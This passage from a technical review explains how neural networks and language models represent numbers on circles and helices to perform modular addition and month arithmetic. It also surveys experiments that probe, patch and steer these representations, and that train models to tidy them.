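sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point reached by starting at *a* and turning by the angle of *b*. The output layer gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

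On a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which together separate the answers much better. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 2.59.

A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues kept only ten directions in the MLP's output, a sine and a cosine for each circle, the network's loss halved. When they removed only those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing.

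They also used ablations to follow the circles through training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the five frequencies increasingly worsened the network's answers on its training pairs, although its accuracy on new pairs had not yet improved. The rotation method was therefore forming gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. That jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed most of the memorized answers.

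### Finding the sum from a midpoint

Rotation requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply their values. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation method the Clock. To test what happens when a network can't use attention this way, they trained networks on addition modulo 59 with the same fixed attention weight for every token. These networks learned to add by another method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

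A clock face shows how this works. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and 3 and 9 are at opposite ends of a line through the center. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on. It needs absolute values for this because it has to treat opposite directions alike. ReLU, the non-linear function in these MLPs, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the MLPs can compute |*x*| as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

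The score for an answer *c* is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's score has both factors, while the Clock's has only the second. The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is 0.87 for 2 + 4, 0.5 for 1 + 5 and zero for 0 + 6, because 0 and 6 are on opposite sides of the clock. The Pizza method therefore fails when two numbers are opposite each other on a circle, so a network needs other circles where they aren't opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a network's circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

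The first factor also makes it possible to tell the methods apart. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in the network with fixed attention, but much less in a network with ordinary attention. Among networks trained with various mixtures of fixed and learned attention, the method switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention grew. However, only 34% of the one-layer networks had clearly circular embeddings, so many of the others must have used some further method.

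Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example network for each and examined the inputs to whole groups of MLP neurons that share a frequency. The Clock should place pairs of numbers on a ring, with each pair at the angle of its sum. In both networks the pairs instead filled a disc, which results from adding the two numbers' points. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with learned attention by this measure. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

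This is convincing for the step they examined. Both kinds of network appear to start by adding two points, and later layers turn the disc into a ring. But networks that start the same way can finish differently, and the outputs of Zhong and colleagues' two examples differed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, also argues for a single method, in which a network solves several small remainder problems and combines the results.

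A calculation can also look disordered because researchers describe it in unsuitable terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number need only a few frequencies if the numbers are put in a different order. In the usual order, the networks seem to use every frequency at once. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers can be ordered as successive powers of 3, which are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their positions in this list, which wraps around like a circle. To multiply 2 by 6, the second and third powers, a network can add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

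### Adding 17 and 25 on four circles

The small networks could use any frequencies that suited them, while language models mostly use periods that fit decimal numbers. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the angles for 17 + 25 are:

| Period | 17 | 25 | Sum of the angles | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | 72° |
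| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | 151.2° |

When a model adds 17 and 25, adding the units digits 7 and 5 on the circle with period 10 goes past a full turn and ends at 2. The circle with period 100 represents the whole numbers 17 and 25, so its sum, 42, already includes the extra ten, and no step carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

To choose an answer, a model could add up the cosines of the differences between these angles and those of each candidate:

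| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| 42 | 4.00 |
| 43 | 1.12 |
| 44 | 1.49 |
| 52 | 3.81 |
| 142 | 4.00 |

The circles with short periods easily rule out 43 and 44, but only the one with the longest period separates 42 from 52. This fits GPT-J's tendency to miss by 10. All four circles repeat after 100, so the model needs something else to rule out 142. The straight-line part of the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J could do this.

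### From the two numbers to the last token

To add 17 and 25, a language model must first bring together information from their separate tokens. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), by Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, located this step with causal mediation analysis, a method much like activation patching. They found that attention carried information about the numbers to the last token, where MLPs in later layers produced information about the result.

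Zhou and colleagues took a GPT-2 XL model fine-tuned on addition and removed either the slow or the fast waves from the outputs of its MLPs and attention layers. Removing slow waves from the MLP outputs tended to make answers wrong by round amounts such as 10 or 50, while removing fast waves from the attention outputs tended to make them wrong by only a few units. They concluded that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly works out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

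### The Clock account of GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in GPT-J as a version of the Clock with four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix on that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

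They tested the first step by patching fitted helices into the numbers' tokens, which worked almost as well as patching the real activations. To test the second, they patched the attention heads at the last token and found that 20 of the model's 448 heads accounted for 84% of the total effect. They then replaced these heads' outputs with fitted helices, limiting eleven heads to passing on the helices of the two numbers and five to writing the helix of the sum to the output, while allowing four to do both. The replacements preserved almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect, so most of these heads seem to have the proposed roles.

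The evidence for the last two steps comes mainly from the MLPs. Eleven of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the effect of patching them all. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resembled the helix of the sum and influenced the answer mainly through later components. From layer 19 on, the MLPs had more direct influence on the logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also examined individual neurons. When they kept 4,587 of them, about 1% of the total, and fixed the rest at their average activity, GPT-J still completed 80% of the sums. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell in waves as the two numbers and their sum changed, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the inputs with fitted waves preserved about three quarters of the performance.

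The calculation within the third step is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs multiply sines and cosines as in the identities above, but they couldn't isolate this in GPT-J. They note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated it in the small network either. Finding the helix for 42 at the last token doesn't show how the model got the sum, because a model that looked it up in a table of memorized sums could produce the same helix. Any successful method has to represent the sum somewhere, and a model that normally represents numbers as helices would probably do so here too.

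For the same reason, the evidence from other models is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper also finds the sum's helix in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and takes this as compelling evidence that both use the Clock. But it doesn't trace their components in the same detail, and patching in the helix had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

### Rules of thumb and parallel pathways

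Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each follow a simple rule. For example, a neuron might respond when a number falls within a certain range and raise the probability of the answers that fit. No single neuron finds the correct answer, but more rules support it than any other answer.

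*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found two parallel pathways for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the size of the answer and the other works out its last digit. The model then combines "roughly 90" with "ends in 5" to get 95.

These accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds whenever the sum is a multiple of five looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone, but it could be one of several neurons that together represent a circle with period 5. A neuron that responds to a range of numbers could be part of a slow wave or a straight line. Haiku's two pathways also resemble the slow and fast waves in GPT-2 XL, since a slow wave gives a rough size and a wave with period 10 gives the last digit.

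If a model uses the Clock, the contributions of all the neurons with a given period should add up to an arrow that points to the right angle for every sum. Separate rules wouldn't need to combine this way, as long as enough of them favored the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute working out the last digit mainly to attention, while Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute it to MLPs, though they studied different models and one of those had extra training on addition.

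### Six months after August

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles. A circle seems ideal for calculating with them because both repeat. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by starting at August and making half a turn around the circle.

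Llama answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but only 55% of questions when the total was larger. This already suggested that the model wasn't adding by rotating around a circle, where going from December to January is a step like any other.

To find where the calculation takes place, Feucht and colleagues ran a distributed alignment search on each task separately. At every layer, they looked for small subspaces at the last token that held the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The table shows how often swapping these subspaces in layer 18 changed the output as predicted:

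| Task | Starting item, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often. The layer 18 MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs into an answer in all four tasks. The lower figures for addition mean that the search separated the two numbers less cleanly in that task, possibly because the model had already begun to combine them.

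These swaps show where the answer appears, but not whether Llama represents it as "February" or as "14". To find out, Feucht and colleagues took the answer from "6 + 8 =" at layer 18 and patched it into an unrelated question about months. The model then tended to output "February", as it should if later layers convert 14 into a month. For months, the patch worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching.

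In the other direction, patching the answer from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months questions, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the patch never made a month more likely. The patched activations also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both lead to September and would fall at the same point on the month circle.

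Even when Llama answered incorrectly, as with "twenty months after October", this patch revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum (30 in this example) into a month.

Llama does nevertheless represent the months in a circle, which Feucht and colleagues could read from the activations at the starting month's token in many layers. Llama doesn't rotate this circle, although someone who looked only at the circle and the model's correct answers could easily conclude that it does. The probes searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle at the last token. But such a circle wouldn't explain why an ordinary sum can replace the model's calculation about months.

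The weekday results are less consistent. Patching from weekdays into addition gave sums four too high if Monday counts as 1, while steering worked best with Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues are confident that Llama adds in this task too, but say they don't understand how it numbers the days.

### The 28 addition neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that do the adding. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction. They measured what fraction of this direction's length lay inside the subspace that holds the answer to ordinary sums. For a random direction, the fraction would be about 0.06. They kept the neurons with a fraction above 0.4, a cutoff they chose by eye. This left 28 neurons, which is 0.2% of the MLP. Almost all the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

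They then removed either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the same MLP. The figures for months, weekdays and hours are for amounts of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18's MLP | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

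The last two columns are strong evidence that these 28 neurons matter, since removing them (0.2% of the MLP) did much more damage than removing all the others. They don't add by themselves, however. Both experiments kept the model's other layers, which bring the numbers to the last token and turn the sum into an answer. When the MLP had only these 28 neurons, most of the extra errors were in sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

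The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Each group writes to the circle with the same period. In its post about the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the participating company Goodfire describes each circle as solving a separate small problem. For 6 + 8, the period-5 group adds remainders of 1 and 3 to get 4, while the period-10 group adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which wraps around to 4. Several numbers fit these results, including 4, 14 and 24, so the longer periods are needed to distinguish them.

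Llama's neurons can also do the multiplication that rotation requires. Its MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron computes two quantities from the activation *h* and multiplies them:

activity = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here *g* and *u* are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use one set of weights mainly to read the starting hour and the other mainly to read the number of hours to add. In one period-5 neuron, for example, the first set responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons use each set of weights to read both numbers.

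The neurons in a group give the answer only in combination. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to about 144 degrees, the angle for 22 on that circle. The groups with periods 2, 10 and 20 also point in the right directions. The Clock predicts this arrangement, which a collection of separate rules wouldn't require. Each neuron still looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone, so the heuristics account may describe Llama's individual neurons fairly well without fully explaining how the model adds.

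Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, some probability moved from the correct month to its neighbors. This is direct evidence that the short periods make the answer more precise, as the scores for 42, 43 and 44 suggested.

### How far the steering goes

Feucht and colleagues also tried to control the answer by changing only the circles. They applied probes trained only on addition to questions about months. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they moved the point on each circle to the angle for 6, which should change the answer from July to June. On average across all the questions, this shifted the probability to the intended month. It also worked for weekdays and hours.

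To get this result, Goodfire had to put the points ten times as far from the center as they normally are. The results also varied widely between questions. Steering worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Goodfire writes that "the proof is in the steering", but a footnote in the same post calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The patches between tasks and the removal of the 28 neurons are better evidence, because the patches used activations that the model had produced itself, and removing the neurons tested whether the model depends on them, which steering can't do.

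*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls the circuit "truly general and reliable" and argues that its discovery supports trusting the model on new examples, as long as the circuit still controls the output. That condition is hard to meet for the answers as a whole. Llama answered only 65% of the months questions correctly for amounts of up to 24 months. When Feucht and colleagues rephrased the question to ask what month a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy fell to 19% for amounts of up to 12 months. They studied only one model and only questions that count forward. They also did not establish how Llama converts a sum such as 14 into February, the step where many of its errors seem to occur.

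## Does changing a representation correct a model's errors?

If an account of how a model represents numbers is right, repairing a faulty representation should turn wrong answers into right ones. This is a harder test than ablation, because almost any damage can make a model add badly, but a random change will rarely change its answer from 2745 to 2645. A correction can still succeed for reasons that have little to do with the account, as when a researcher who knows the right answer writes it into a late layer. A change that fixes some wrong answers may also make many right ones wrong.

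### Reading errors from activations

Probes can often detect that an answer will be wrong before the model writes it. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. It got 3,329 of about 320,000 sums wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of those. So they trained probes to predict only the hundreds digit from the activation at the equals sign, using 800 sums, about half of them errors.

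In the last few layers, most types of probe predicted the digit Gemma was about to write more than 90% of the time. Probes trained to predict the correct digit did about as well. Gemma got about half of the sums wrong, so a probe with 90% accuracy must predict the correct digit in at least 80% of those. Linear regression failed at both tasks, while a circular probe did about as well as a small neural network.

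A probe might have done the addition itself, using the two numbers in the activation. Sun and colleagues argue against this because probes at layer 5 could already decode the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but only probes in late layers could find the correct sum. They conclude that the late activations contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes refine. The later layers might instead only rearrange the two numbers so that a small probe can add them more easily.

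The researchers detected errors by comparing the two predicted digits or by training one probe to classify answers as right or wrong. Most of these detectors were over 90% accurate, and some approached 95%. They were about 85% accurate on word problems in which Gemma wrote each step as an equation. The best detector was 72% accurate when Gemma reasoned in ordinary prose.

These figures come from roughly balanced data, but Gemma gets only about 1% of such sums wrong. If a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, in 10,000 ordinary sums it would flag 95 of the 100 errors and 495 of the 9,900 correct answers, so about five in six warnings would be false.

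Sun and colleagues then used a detector to correct errors in the word problems. When it flagged a step, they added a sentence calling the step suspicious and had Gemma redo it. The best prompts corrected 11.8% of the 178 flagged errors and changed none of the 22 correct steps flagged by mistake. The warnings therefore have some use, but the result doesn't test an account of the representation, because the researchers changed the text and not the activations.

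When Wen and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B again about harder sums, with three ten-digit numbers, it corrected only 0.08% of the wrong digits. Their method uses one probe for the last digit of a column's sum and another for the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5 and the carry potential is 1.51, so 1 is carried and the digit should be 6. If Qwen is about to write 7, the method replaces it with 6.

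This corrected 44% of the wrong digits but introduced errors in 6% of the right ones. Right digits were about six times as common, so overall accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 87.3%. A version that left borderline carries alone reached 89.6%. In a separate test, replacing the carry probe's estimate with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. The carry estimate is therefore the main weakness. But the method does the last step of the addition outside the model, so it doesn't show that Qwen would answer correctly if its own carry estimate were better.

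Wen and colleagues also steered Qwen's final-layer activations from the average for "4 after a carry of 1" toward the average for "5 after a carry of 2". Activations nearer the boundary needed a smaller push to change the digit, as their account predicts. But in the final layer, a push toward 5 does little more than raise the score for writing 5.

### Steering toward the right number

Štefánik and colleagues used their sine-wave probes to correct multiplication and division in three models. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the correct result. For every number *y* from 0 to 999, they then started from a random vector and adjusted it until the probe read it as *y*. Whenever the model gave a wrong answer, they mixed the vector for the right answer, *e_y*, into the activation *h*:

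h_new = α · h + (1 − α) · e_y

With α = 1 the activation stays the same, and with α = 0 the new vector replaces it completely. In the best cases, changing the activation corrected 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Vectors made with the new probe almost always worked better than those made with an older sine-wave probe.

The experiment shows that later layers can turn vectors built from the probe into the intended answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model's errors came from poorly formed waves. The researchers supplied the right answer themselves and steered only the cases the model had gotten wrong, so they did not test whether steering would spoil correct answers. They also chose the best α for each layer, operation and probe, which biases the highest figures upward. A vector made without any waves, such as the average activation for each answer, might work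 just as well.

Whether steering helps can depend on its strength. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered a small model that counts objects in images. Pushes along a probe's direction improved its counting up to a certain strength and harmed it beyond that, while random pushes only made it worse.

Štefánik and colleagues also looked for correct results that appear in a model's layers but not in its final answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, probes found the correct result in at least one layer for 26% of multiplication errors and 94% of division errors. Probing every layer gives many chances to succeed, so these figures probably overstate how often the model had reached the right answer. The researchers then removed one layer at a time, choosing layers after which the probes often stopped finding the correct result. This improved accuracy in four of six cases. For example, removing layer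 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. Removing a layer this way doesn't require knowing the right answer to each problem, but it changes much more than the waves.

### Corrections that break right answers

A push may change wrong answers without any connection to what makes them wrong. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model's arithmetic was right except for a plus or minus sign. In one of their two tasks, models calculated the determinants of 4 × 4 matrices, where the signs of the terms alternate. The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and subtracted a "minus" direction from the activations in a few late layers. The table shows how often the strongest push changed the sign:

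| Model | Wrong minus signs | Right minus signs | Right plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

Pushes of the same size in random directions changed only one of 923 wrong minus signs across both tasks, so the effect is specific to the direction. But in every model except Phi-4, the original push changed a larger share of the right minus signs than of the wrong ones. The direction represents "minus" but doesn't distinguish mistaken minus signs from correct ones. Steering only the errors, as Štefánik and colleagues did, would not have revealed this.

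Agarwal and colleagues also replaced activations in wrong solutions with average activations from correct ones, but this corrected almost none of the wrong solutions. The reverse replacement made many correct answers wrong, including 79 of 107 in one test on Mistral.

A correction can fail even when it targets the right layers, as Phi-4 shows. The sign of its answer emerged in the same late layers as in the other models, but about 15 layers contributed to it. On determinants, the wrong sign's logit was typically 17.8 higher than the correct sign's, making the wrong sign about 50 million times as likely. A small change to the representation can't overcome that gap, even if it is in the right direction.

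Outside arithmetic, too, steering can leave most errors uncorrected even when probes detect the relevant information accurately. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), probes detected hazards almost perfectly, but the best steering method failed to correct 76% of the cases the model had missed.

### Training the model to tidy its circles

Todd and colleagues changed how Llama 3.1 8B produces its representations, instead of editing its activations while it answers. They extended the months task of Feucht and colleagues to amounts up to 95 months, and Llama answered 36.3% of these questions correctly.

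They first trained Llama on the correct answers in the usual way, using only questions where the month's number plus the amount was at most 24. They kept its original weights fixed and trained a LoRA, a small set of additional weights, in one early layer. Accuracy rose to 71.9%. The training also brought the circles for the sum at layer 18 closer to ideal circles. For periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the share of variation that ideal circles explained rose by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods.

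To find out whether tidier circles could themselves improve the answers, they then trained a new LoRA with no reference to the answer. Probes trained on ordinary addition supplied circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and for the amount. Each value had a target point on each circle. For an amount of 4, the target on the period-10 circle was at 144 degrees, after a rotation to match the model's own orientation. Training minimized

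L = L_mean + 0.3 · L_spread

The first term is the squared distance between each value's average activation and its target, averaged over the values. The second term keeps the points from collapsing onto their averages by holding their scatter near a chosen level. The new weights were in layer 4, but the loss measured only the circles at the last token in layer 18. The table compares the results:

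| Month's number plus amount | Original model | Trained on answers | Trained on circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 24 (used in training) | 79.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 25 to 48 | 22.9% | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| 49 to 96 | 27.4% | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| All questions | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

The overall figures are for each method's best settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%. Training on circles is therefore about as good as training on answers, and it may generalize better to large sums. It still needs labels, because the researchers specified the starting month and the amount for every training question, which together determine the answer.

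They applied the same idea to line breaking, training the model to represent the character count at layer 5 as an ideal helix. The training lines had up to 150 characters. On lines of up to 300 characters, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after training on the text itself. With five or more earlier lines as examples, the errors of the two trained models differed by only about 0.4 characters. The helix training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%. The months training did not lower the score.

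### How much does the shape matter?

Todd and colleagues also tried other training targets:

| Training target | Months accuracy | Line-breaking error, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Points evenly spaced on a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| The number itself, read by a linear probe | 45.9% | 7.9 |
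| Ideal shape in random directions | 28.4% | 10.6 |

On the months task, the ideal circles beat every alternative, and random directions made Llama worse than it was at the start. Assigning the values to the wrong points on the circles lowered accuracy to 10.2%. These controls are good evidence that the circles contain something relevant to the task. But a straight line produced almost two thirds of the gain. Training only the period-2 feature, which separates odd numbers from even ones, gave 63.0%, and training more than six periods did worse than that. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on a complete set of ideal circles.

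The shape matters less for line breaking. The error with a linear target was within 0.6 characters of the error with the helix, and even a helix in random directions produced nearly half of the improvement. The three main directions of the count averages are necessary for Llama to do this task, yet training an ideal helix in them hardly helped, leaving an error of 13.2 characters. Training in the probes' directions gave the best results, although removing those directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters.

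*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) also reports better performance on an inference task after training on geometry alone. Such training can therefore help in other tasks, but this doesn't show that the model uses the trained geometry.

### Why patching the circles did almost nothing

To test whether the tidied circles caused the better answers, Todd and colleagues ran both models on each months question and copied only the coordinates on the trained circles from the new model into the original. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, about the same as after patching a random subspace. In the line-breaking task, patching the trained helix lowered the error only from 13.5 characters to 12.9. Patches from the model trained on answers did no better in either task.

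The months results almost completely rule out the explanation that later parts of the model had changed and only the trained version could use the new circles. The new weights are in layer 4, so every layer after 18 is the same in both models. Todd and colleagues also found the directions at layer 18 along which the two models' activations differed most. Patching 16 of these raised the original model's accuracy to 68.9%, and patching 64 raised it to 73.0%. The original model's later layers can therefore use the changed activations, but most of the improvement lies outside the trained circles.

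To test what those 16 directions contain, the researchers replaced the trained model's coordinates for each question with the average over all questions that had the same sum. The original model still reached 60.5%. It reached only 22.2% with averages over questions that had the same amount, and 20.7% with averages over questions that had the same starting month. The patch therefore mainly carries the sum, although the training had targeted only the two numbers being added.

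This suggests that the patch came too late. Llama adds the month and the amount at layer 18, and if it has already added them before the patch, tidying the inputs can't change the sum. But during training, the loss at layer 18 changes the weights in layer 4, which can improve the inputs before Llama adds them. The tidy circles at layer 18 would then result from better earlier processing, which copying the circles would not reproduce.

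The line-breaking result seems to need a different explanation. The trained directions may be readable but mostly unused, as the ablation suggests. Moving the activations along them during training may also have changed other directions that the model does use. The improvement was harder to isolate than in the months task. At layer 5, patching the 64 directions of greatest difference had no effect, while patching 1,024 recovered about 68% of the improvement. In layers 14 to 20, patching 64 directions recovered about as much, so the useful information seems to be concentrated in fewer directions in later layers.

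A similar gap appears in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), which tries to repair a damaged language model by training it to match an intact one. Matching the intact model's outputs restored the damaged model's abilities, but its internal representations were no better aligned with the intact model's than when it was trained to match those representations directly.

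Todd and colleagues describe their results as a "functional validation" of the earlier accounts. This is a fair description of the support for the choice of variables, since the model improves when its activations represent the month, the amount or the character count more clearly. But it is too strong for the claim that tidier circles or a tidier helix cause the better answers, and the patches are evidence against that claim for the coordinates they tested. The patches don't contradict the evidence that Llama solves these problems by adding. The useful part of the patch was mostly the sum, as expected if it adds. Patching only the circles for the sum would test the addition account more directly.

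### Building the circles in

Designers can also give a model circular representations from the start. In FoNE (Fourier Number Embedding), every number is a single token, and its embedding contains sines and cosines of the number's value, with two dimensions per digit and periods based on powers of ten. For example, 327 has angles of 252, 97.2 and 117.7 degrees for periods of 10, 100 and 1,000. For the period of 10, 17 also has an angle of 252 degrees, so the model doesn't have to learn from text that the two numbers end in the same digit.

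In *FoNE* (2026), Zhou, Fu and colleagues used this code to train a transformer with 38 million parameters from scratch. It did better at addition, subtraction and multiplication than the much larger Llama 3.2 1B, which had been fine-tuned. FoNE was the only method they tested that solved every one of more than 100,000 test problems. On six-digit decimal addition, it reached 99% accuracy with 1/64 of the data needed when numbers were split into ordinary tokens or single digits.

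FoNE also avoids splitting numbers into several tokens, which may account for part of the gain. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares FoNE with other codes that use one token per number. It agrees that FoNE makes addition simple, since adding a number rotates each point by a fixed angle, but it judges the code unsuitable under the paper's own list of requirements. Multiplication is less simple because the size of the rotation depends on the number being multiplied. Multiplying by 3, for example, triples every angle.

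FoNE shows that a transformer can calculate very well with circular representations of numbers if it has them from the start of training. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model relies on these representations when it calculates. OLMo 2 32B adds almost perfectly, though its embeddings show little sign of them.
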